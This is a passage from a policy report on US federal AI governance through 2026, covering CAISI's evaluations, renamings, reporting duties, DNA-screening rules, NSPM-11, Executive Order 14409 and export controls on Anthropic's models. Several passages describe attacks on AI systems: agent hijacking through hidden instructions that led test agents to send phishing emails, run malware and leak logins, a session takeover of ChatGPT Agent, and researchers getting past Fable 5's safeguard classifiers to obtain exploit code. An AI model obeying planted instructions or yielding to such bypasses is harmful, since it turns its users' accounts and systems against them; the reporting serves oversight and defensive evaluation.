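| Did jailbreaks work? | With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. |
| Did the models repeat propaganda? | The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. |

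An AI agent is a model that can act for its user, for instance by reading email and opening files. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a message or a web page. The center tested these attacks in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

The jailbreaking result is the strongest because both percentages are public and small differences in method could not explain the gap between them. The hijacking ratio is harder to interpret. An attack that works 12 times as often could succeed 24 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, or 60 percent instead of 5, which are very different risks for a user. The cost comparison depends on the choice of a single American model, so it does not show that American models are cheaper in general.

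The evaluation is also limited as a safety baseline because it ranks models against each other. A developer whose model did better than R1-0528 would still not know whether it was safe enough to release. The center chose to evaluate DeepSeek's models in support of a policy of competition with China, and Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. That does not make the measurements wrong, but it makes independent replication more valuable. Other researchers can attempt it because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

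The center evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026, according to NIST. It later assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

The institute also continued to test American models after its first renaming, though the public learned about some of this testing from the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, CAISI's testers could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. The 2024 agreement had provided for this kind of cooperation, which took place under the administration that had revoked the order behind the institute's original work.

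The center has added partners through newer agreements. Besides the research agreement with Scale AI that led to DualChem, it has signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit. It also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to support the evaluation of AI systems during federal procurement. That could make the center's methods influential without any new regulation, because companies that want to sell to the government have a reason to do well on its tests.

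Work with other countries has changed less than one might expect from the 2025 mandate. The center has continued to work with Britain's institute, which changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. The network that Raimondo planned also survives, but its members have dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, a name that describes the work governments with different policies can most easily share. Under this name, it has published a list of key practices and open questions.

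NIST continued its work on measurement with two more documents in 2026. According to NIST, AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyze their results. AI 800-4 draws on workshops and published research to describe how organizations monitor AI systems after deployment and what makes this difficult.

Judging by its output, CAISI has kept the institute's technical work and contacts with companies. The largest visible change is whose models it reports on. The institute's first two public evaluations covered American models that developers had handed over before release, while CAISI's best-known evaluations cover Chinese models that anyone can download. CAISI may test American models just as thoroughly in private, especially since 2026, when it gained a role in the federal review of models before release.

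### Changes of leadership

The center's leadership has had less continuity. Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, within weeks of the revocation and four months before the institute was first renamed. Collin Burns held the job for no more than a week in April 2026.

Chris Fall took over the same month. Fall had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science, advised Commerce's deputy secretary, and worked for three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Commerce confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July 2026, about three months after the appointment. A department official indicated that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

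If so, the resignation is poor evidence of a policy dispute. It would also mean that the center had no permanent director even before Fall left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, described the timing as delicate for federal technology policy because the government was still working out how to oversee the most advanced models.

NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. He had reportedly spent the previous weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post, and Commerce officials expected to name someone within weeks. An acting head who also runs NIST can speak with NIST's full authority, which helps when a developer and an auditor disagree about what a document means. But that person also has a large agency to manage, and someone who expects to leave the post soon has little reason to begin guidance that takes two years to finish.

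### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The second renaming began at the launch of the AI Action Plan in July 2025, when Trump said "I don't like the name artificial anything" and asked for a change. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces what followed. Trump suggested "supreme intelligence" in December 2025, and on 19 September 2026 he opened a poll of several other options on his social media site. Three days later, he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would use "super intelligence" in all its documents.

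Trump made this formal on 29 September 2026 with an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The executive branch must use "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", and it "will not acknowledge" the older terms in any applicable setting. Both requirements apply "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The order's stated reason is that the new term better reflects how quickly the technology is advancing and what it promises.

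Congress wrote "artificial intelligence" into the National AI Initiative Act and many other laws, and only Congress can change that wording. An agency that carries out such a law must therefore still be able to connect its "SI" program to a statute about "AI".

Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability, so a reader who does not know about the order could mistake an ordinary federal document on testing chatbots for guidance on such AI.

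Officials and some companies took up the term quickly. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, used it at the United Nations the day after Trump's speech. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit, and Mark Zuckerberg used the term on a call with Meta's investors. On 13 November, a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, whether AI might have caused a nationwide halt to flights. Before answering, Mullin said "we call it 'SI' around here", though Hendrix thought he was almost joking.

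By mid-October 2026, the NSA was calling the NIST center CAISSI in a press release. The center's tasks barely changed. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's six tasks from June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that "NIST staff" replaces two mentions of the Information Technology Laboratory, NIST's computing division. This could reflect a change in how NIST divides the work, but the page gives no reason.

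### Titles, links and searches

The order has made older federal work on AI harder to find and cite, even where agencies have kept all of it. For example, the center's page now uses AISI's old address. A 2024 report might have linked to that address to show that the institute dealt with risks to individual rights. The link would still work, but it would no longer support the claim, because the page now lists CAISI's six tasks, none of which mentions individual rights.

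NIST first published its main topic page on AI in June 2017 and changed it on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed the order. The page is now titled "Super intelligence" but keeps its original publication date, so a citation built from those details reads NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). That makes it look as if NIST had used the term nine years before the order.

Agencies have also applied the new wording to other earlier work. NIST held its workshop on incident management in May 2026, four months before the order, but described it in the November report as a workshop on "SI" incidents. The White House has gone further on *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a site that presents Trump's policies. The table lists some of the older names that readers may need when searching.

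| Subject | Older name | Name in use since autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing center at NIST | AI Safety Institute, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| July 2025 order on technology exports | Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack | "The American SI Stack" on the White House site |
| Competition for students and teachers | Presidential AI Challenge | Presidential SI Challenge |
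| Security center at the NSA | Artificial Intelligence Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center |

The second row is the most likely to cause a mistake. "The American SI Stack" is only a description on a website, and the July 2025 order had "AI" in its title when Trump signed it. A lawyer who searched a legal database for the newer phrase could miss the order.

Links are another difficulty because the National Science Foundation has changed some of its web addresses. The address of its page NSF's *Super Intelligence* ends in "si". In January 2026, the House Science Committee's briefing cited pages in the same part of the site under an address containing "ai". Older references like these work only as long as the foundation redirects the old addresses to the new ones.

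Some of the old names remain on NIST's website. The AI Risk Management Framework keeps its title on the retitled topic page, and the address of NIST's list of related laws and orders still contains "artificial-intelligence". On CAISSI's page, the assessment of GLM-5.2 still appears under the name CAISI. This preserves some of the historical record, but a search for only the old or new term will miss part of NIST's work. Searching by document number is more reliable, since "AI 800-1" finds the misuse guidance whatever NIST calls the technology, though newer drafts are numbered in the SP 2400 series.

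The State Department has a clearer rule about which wording to change. Right after Trump's speech at the United Nations, one of its officials told American diplomats to change all references in their documents and positions. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported on 20 October that a later, more detailed internal cable applies the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but leaves legal language and historical records unchanged. A diplomat would therefore say "SI" in a speech about an agreement on artificial intelligence but leave the text of the agreement alone. The cable covers only the State Department, so it does not protect the wording of NIST's older pages.

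## Reporting duties, agency rules and gene-synthesis screening

Four measures that came out of the 2023 order were more than advisory. Developers of the largest AI models had to report to the government, and agencies had to follow OMB's rules on their own use of AI. Scientists with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders, and military and intelligence agencies had to follow a national security memorandum. By December 2026, the Trump administration had replaced all but the reporting duty, which lapsed without a formal decision.

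### The duty to report large training runs

The order's reporting duty covered companies developing potential dual-use foundation models and anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September, it published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) for a permanent system of quarterly reports.

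The reporting duty rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to study whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 executive order delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which has used it to survey many industries.

BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and security software would build advanced models into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies could make such models and how reliable and secure the models were. BIS also wanted the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model helped people make biological weapons. These results are the hardest part to fit into a study of industrial capacity, but BIS argued that they would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counteract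 dangerous capabilities. The act's definition of national defense helps that argument, because it includes homeland security and aid to critical infrastructure abroad. The rule never became final, so no court had to decide whether the argument was valid.

The order set two thresholds for models, based on the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, and the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, was 10^23. A computing cluster counted as large if its machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second.

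A cluster at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's maximum speed. At 40 percent, the same run would take 29 days. A cluster of this size needs roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip in 2024, so few organizations had one. The biological threshold is far easier to reach. A laboratory with 1,000 of those chips, running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, would reach it in about three days.

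Companies also had to count operations in the same way. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A company that counted this as one would have recorded a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as 0.6 × 10^26, below the reporting threshold.

A threshold based on computing power is useful mainly because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only afterward. However, computing power is an indirect measure of danger, and as developers learn to train models more efficiently, a dangerous model may fall below a fixed limit. BIS expected to update the thresholds for this reason. At the time of the proposal, it thought all or virtually all models in use fell below the general threshold.

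**The reports.** Four times a year, a company would have told BIS about any training run or cluster above the limits that it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company had 30 days to answer, about:

- its training activities and how it protected them
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests and any measures taken in response
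- other matters affecting safety, reliability or national security.

A company that stopped such work would still have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. That is little work for a company able to afford such a training run, though the estimate leaves out the risk that sensitive information might leak.

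The order set a lower reporting threshold for biological models, but BIS left it out of the proposed rule and planned to cover those models in a separate survey. The rule itself would therefore not have required developers to report a large genetic model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, 101 days after the comment period closed. BIS had listed the order as one of the proposed rule's legal authorities, so it could no longer issue the text unchanged. As of early December 2026, Commerce does not appear to have published a final rule or a notice withdrawing the proposal. Developers have no quarterly reporting duty under it.

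Even a final rule would have given outside auditors little information, because Section 705 prohibits the government from publishing what developers report unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. The Congressional Research Service describes current federal policy on AI as largely voluntary, and a June 2026 order asks developers for early access to some models without requiring it.

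### Rules for agencies' own use of AI

OMB memorandum M-24-10, issued on 28 March 2024, required agencies to manage the risks of their own use of AI, for instance to decide on benefits or help control a power grid. OMB issued it under both the 2023 order and the AI in Government Act of 2020, in which Congress had told OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and keep it up to date.

OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, 73 days after the revocation. The new memorandum puts more emphasis on rapid adoption but keeps the same basic method. An agency identifies its riskiest uses of AI, applies minimum practices to them, and stops any use that does not comply unless an official grants a waiver.

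| Provision | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI, covering both safety and rights |
| Practices for all covered uses | Impact assessment, realistic testing, independent evaluation, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, public notice | Impact assessment with an independent review, testing before use, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, feedback from users and the public |
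| Extra practices where rights are at stake | Checks for discrimination, consultation with affected groups, notice to people harmed by a decision, human review, a way to opt out where practicable | No separate list |
| Waivers | The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work | The same test, plus an exemption for limited pilot programs |
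| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Deadline for an agency's AI strategy | One year | 180 days |

The differences matter most to people affected by a decision. Suppose an agency uses a model to recommend which disability claims to reject. Under M-24-10, the agency had to check whether the model treated some groups worse, tell rejected claimants that AI was involved, and let people choose a human alternative where practicable. Under M-25-21, it must still assess the model's effects on civil rights and offer an appeal, but it no longer has separate duties to test for discrimination, notify rejected claimants or let people opt out. Claimants who do not know a model was involved may find it harder to appeal.

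Merging the categories helps agencies because they no longer need to decide which list applies to the many systems that affect both safety and rights. The pilot exemption is harder to assess because it lets agencies learn from a small trial before completing all the paperwork, but a trial can still harm the people in it.

M-24-10's deadline had passed 50 days before the revocation. Agencies that had missed it now had until April 2026, 16 months after the original deadline, to apply a similar set of practices.

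**Grants.** *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025), a study of federal grantmaking, found that neither memorandum covers AI that agencies pay for through grants. Advocacy groups had asked OMB to include grants in M-24-10, but OMB exempted them and only suggested that grantmakers could adopt its practices voluntarily.

The omission leaves many consequential uses uncovered. In 2023, for example, the Department of Housing and Urban Development gave public housing officials money for security cameras. Some officials used the cameras with facial recognition to track tenants, or used recordings to justify evictions. The department said the officials had broken no rules, because the grant did not ban such uses. It later banned automated surveillance in new grants.

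Bateyko and Levy searched 40,514 notices of grants from civilian agencies from 2009 to 2024. They found 407 that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it, but only nine programs with criteria or conditions specific to AI. Their search would miss grantees who used AI when the notice didn't mention it, as in the housing case. They contrasted the small number of AI conditions with biosecurity, where the 2023 order led to conditions on grant money.

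### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. They can also buy a benchtop synthesizer and make DNA themselves. To screen an order, a supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order.

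The government first issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The 2023 executive order then tied screening to research funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the details on 29 April 2024 in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

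The framework relied on agencies' power to attach conditions to grants. Suppliers did not have to join, but those that did not join would lose customers who were spending federal money. Privately funded laboratories could still buy from any supplier.

According to a guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. They could choose their own screening software. The required length was due to fall to 50 nucleotides on 13 October 2026. Checking shorter stretches catches smaller pieces of a dangerous gene, but it also creates more work because short stretches are more likely to match something harmless.

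**The May 2025 order.** Parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Trump had revoked the 2023 order by then, but agencies could still impose the condition under their own powers over grants. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the framework.

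OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, the framework's status was unclear. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the May order as countermanding the funding requirements. The health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, was less definite. In its *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, it added a notice that agencies would revise or replace the framework, but left a description of the framework's requirements in place below. A university buyer could reasonably have concluded from this either that the old rules still applied or that they were on hold.

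In June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organize an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA. Later that month, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP to ask whether it was considering tighter rules and what further legal authority it needed from Congress. The letter cited an archived copy of the 2024 framework because the White House had taken down the original.

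**The 2026 policy.** On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The table compares the two.

| Subject | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
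|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same, including organizations to which recipients pass on money |
| Length screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | Every order of 50 or more nucleotides |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice | Software verified by NIST |
| Evidence that a supplier complies | Mostly its own statement | Certification, with NIST testing both suppliers and software |
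| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | New machines must also refuse any job that verified software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Reports by suppliers | Reports from the screening software's operators too, sent directly to authorities such as the FBI |

A researcher who breaks the policy's rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years.

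The new policy is therefore stricter than the one it replaced, but it takes effect later. Its requirements phase in over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027. Under the old schedule, screening at 50 nucleotides would have begun a year earlier.

Several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language summary of a *Science* article. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought it would make misuse harder but warned that an attacker could order short fragments from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers can offer to buy back or exchange old machines but don't have to. She added that people can alter an existing organism's DNA without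 synthesizing all of it.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about the policy's reach abroad, arguing that foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt US screening requirements without any treaty. This is plausible for large companies with many federally funded customers. Suppliers that sell only to private laboratories are less likely to do so, and NTI thinks they have little reason to bear the cost.

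NIST has the largest new job. It must write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test the software and suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST verifies software late, suppliers cannot meet the requirements on time. The 2024 framework avoided this risk by letting suppliers choose their own tools.

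A later president can revise the policy as easily as Trump replaced the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised this problem in its July 2025 recommendations to OSTP, asking for support in getting Congress to write the funding condition into law and extend screening beyond federally funded work (ARI, 2025). NTI made a similar case after the new policy came out. Bills in both chambers of Congress would cover private buyers.

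### The national security memorandum

M-24-10 did not apply to national security systems, which include military command systems and intelligence networks. Biden covered these systems in National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, which directed agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect the companies that developed it.

A separate risk framework accompanied the memorandum and banned some uses of AI, such as removing human control from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, it required risk assessments, testing, monitoring and human oversight, and set a procedure for waivers. Agencies also had to keep an inventory of high-impact uses and train their staff. The legal basis was the president's authority over the executive branch and the armed forces, so no statute required a later president to keep any of it.

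Trump left the 2024 memorandum in place in January 2025 and replaced it in full on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The clause does not name the risk framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, since the framework was the main guidance issued with the 2024 memorandum.

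Section 3(c) of the new memorandum left the framework's replacement to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, a group of agencies that sets security policy. They had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue new rules on governing AI. These rules should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, so OMB's civilian memorandum is now the model for the military and intelligence agencies. Trump ended the old guidance immediately, before the new rules were ready. He also did not require officials to publish the rules, and the memorandum has a classified annex.

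NSPM-11 has four themes: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Its requirements include:

- access to the best commercial models from several suppliers, to avoid dependence on one company
- contracts that prevent a supplier from disabling a system or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval
- systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllable" means that people can monitor a system and correct it
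- a joint strategy for managing AI risks, due within 120 days
- standard methods for testing AI in national security, also due within 120 days.

The memorandum prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. It does not repeat the 2024 framework's more specific ban concerning nuclear weapons. The new rules or the classified annex may contain an equivalent ban, but outsiders cannot tell from the public text.

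Commentators disagreed about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive change from putting governance first to putting speed first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticized the memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. By contrast, Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) described the memorandum and the June executive order on AI security as signs of a more cautious approach after the deregulation of early 2025.

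These readings compare NSPM-11 with different starting points. It gives less public detail about forbidden uses than Biden's memorandum did and puts more weight on rapid deployment. But it requires much more testing and control than Trump's first AI order, which treated existing rules mainly as obstacles. The testing requirements are still weak evidence of caution, because they mainly concern whether a system works for the military and stays under its command, and do not directly address harm to the public.

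When NSPM-11 replaced Biden's memorandum in June 2026, it also ended the last Biden-era presidential instruction for NIST to write its misuse guidance. NSPM-11 gives NIST no new task, but NIST can still finish the guidance under its statutory powers.

### Why only one of the four lapsed

The outcomes do not match the strength of the legal powers behind them.

| Instrument | Main source of authority | What happened | Days from revocation to replacement |
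|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers | Defense Production Act, which allows but does not require such reports | Lapsed; rule never final | No replacement |
| M-24-10 | OMB's authority over agencies, and a statute requiring guidance | Replaced by M-25-21 | 73 |
| DNA screening framework | Conditions on federal grants | Replaced by a stricter policy | 654 |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | The president's authority over the executive branch | Replaced by NSPM-11 | 501 |

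Whether a statute required a policy or only permitted it explains the policy's survival better than whether it had statutory backing at all. The reporting duty had such backing but did not outlast the national security memorandum. Congress allowed the president to collect information from industry, but it required OMB to issue guidance on AI. Commerce could therefore let its reporting proposal lapse, while OMB needed some kind of memorandum in place.

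Even so, the statute probably does not explain why OMB acted so quickly, since Trump had also given it a 60-day deadline. A deadline alone does not explain it either, because OSTP had one for DNA screening and missed it by 15 months. OMB only had to revise a memorandum it controlled, while OSTP needed a policy that many funding agencies could apply, with technical standards for an industry outside the government.

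Whether the administration needed a measure for its own work better explains what happened to it. The administration wanted agencies and the armed forces to use more AI, and they needed rules for doing so. It also wanted tighter control of risky biological research, which screening supported. Hopkins adds that DNA screening had support from both parties and the industry. The reporting duty gave the government information about AI companies, but the administration had come into office promising to remove burdens on them.

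Whom each instrument could reach depended on its source of authority. OMB's memorandum and the national security memorandum bind only the government, and the DNA policy reaches companies only if they want federally funded customers. Of these powers, only the Defense Production Act could compel a company with no government contract or grant. The revocation left that act and the 2012 delegation to Commerce in place and removed only the president's instruction to use them on AI developers.

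## The return of federal frontier-model review in 2026

On 2 June 2026, 498 days after revoking the 2023 order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models, or frontier models, before wider release. The order mainly concerns models that could help people break into computer systems. Participation is voluntary, and the threshold for review is classified. In August, the White House said it had finished the detailed framework for these reviews, but it did not publish the text. Before the framework was ready, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks.

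### How the order took shape

Federal policy had begun to change before the order. In early May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

Trump called off a planned signing of the order on 21 May. That draft would have given the government 90 days of access to a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and the final order cut this to 30. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut a "minor win" for the technology industry but thought the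 order was otherwise much the same as earlier drafts. The government would still decide which models the order covered.

The shorter, 30-day period is long enough for automated benchmarks and most red-teaming, but it may not be long enough for a laboratory trial like the 2025 one with novices, which ran from June to August. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer less. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks.

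### What the order covers

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 or 60 days for every task except criminal enforcement.

| Task | Responsible officials | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the cyber defenses of national security, military and civilian federal systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Department of Defense, which the order calls the Department of War; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 2 July 2026 |
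| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | 2 July 2026 |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws | OMB | 2 July 2026 |
| Create a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August 2026 |
| Design a voluntary framework for government access to models | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August 2026 |
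| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August 2026 |
| Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney general | No date |

The framework has to let a developer do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. If it is, give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
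3. Work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to those partners. General release may come later, so the public could wait well over a month for a model that goes through every step.

The order leaves the director of the NSA to set the threshold for a covered frontier model, using the classified benchmarks and after consulting other officials. Because those benchmarks measure cyber abilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the order. Such a model could have met the 2023 order's broader definition of a dual-use foundation model.

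If many organizations use AI to scan the same software, they may repeatedly report the same flaws, along with some that are not real, leaving its maintainers to sort through the reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to address this by coordinating the scanning, confirming which flaws exist and deciding which ones need patches first. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury did not specifically ask for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request.

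Section 3(c) rules out using the order's section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This was a limited concession. Just Security, a forum on law and national security, argued that the administration could lawfully have created such a requirement only under an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress. The clause also leaves agencies' powers under other laws unchanged.

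### The 2023 and 2026 orders compared

The Congressional Research Service found that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the 2023 order. It also described a shift from AI safety (such as making models act according to human values) to AI security (such as protecting systems from cyberattacks). The table compares the main functions.

| Function | 2023 order | 2026 order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
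| Learning about new models before release | Mandatory reports by developers, including their test results | Government access for up to 30 days | Returned, but voluntary |
| Deciding which models to cover | Published definition and computing thresholds | Threshold based on cyber ability | Returned, but classified |
| Setting out how to test models | Public NIST guidance | Benchmarking run by security agencies | Returned, but classified |
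| Using AI to find software flaws | Pilot project on government systems | Clearinghouse that includes industry | Returned and expanded |
| Protecting critical infrastructure | Risk assessments and safety guidelines | Defensive tools, services and early access to models | Returned as practical help, without the assessments |
| Assessing CBRN risks | Homeland Security report and National Academies study | No equivalent | Did not return |
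| Covering models that might evade human control | Part of the definition of a dual-use foundation model | No equivalent | Did not return |

The 2026 order goes further than the 2023 order in letting officials test models themselves, rather than read companies' reports of their own tests. The AI Safety Institute had already done such testing under separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But participation is voluntary under the 2026 order, so a company with something to hide could decline, whereas the 2023 reporting duty would have applied to every developer above the threshold.

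NIST wrote the testing guidance under the 2023 order, but now the security agencies only have to consult it. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a disagreement within the administration. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI, NIST's testing center, was already doing. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was reportedly among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

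On 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, raised the reported ban in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August, Representative Khanna, a Democrat, asked Commerce to justify it (*Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI*, 2026). But Khanna also quoted a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by CAISI and its British counterpart. CAISI's website also includes its assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. If officials did order a halt, it was therefore either temporary or did not cover every foreign model.

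### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work.

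On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export license for a particular item. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a license to give either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

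Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers behind the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation covers items that foreign military intelligence services might obtain. According to the law firm, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's statutory powers.

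Commerce does not appear to have published any assessment with the letter or after it. Anthropic complained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to the company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

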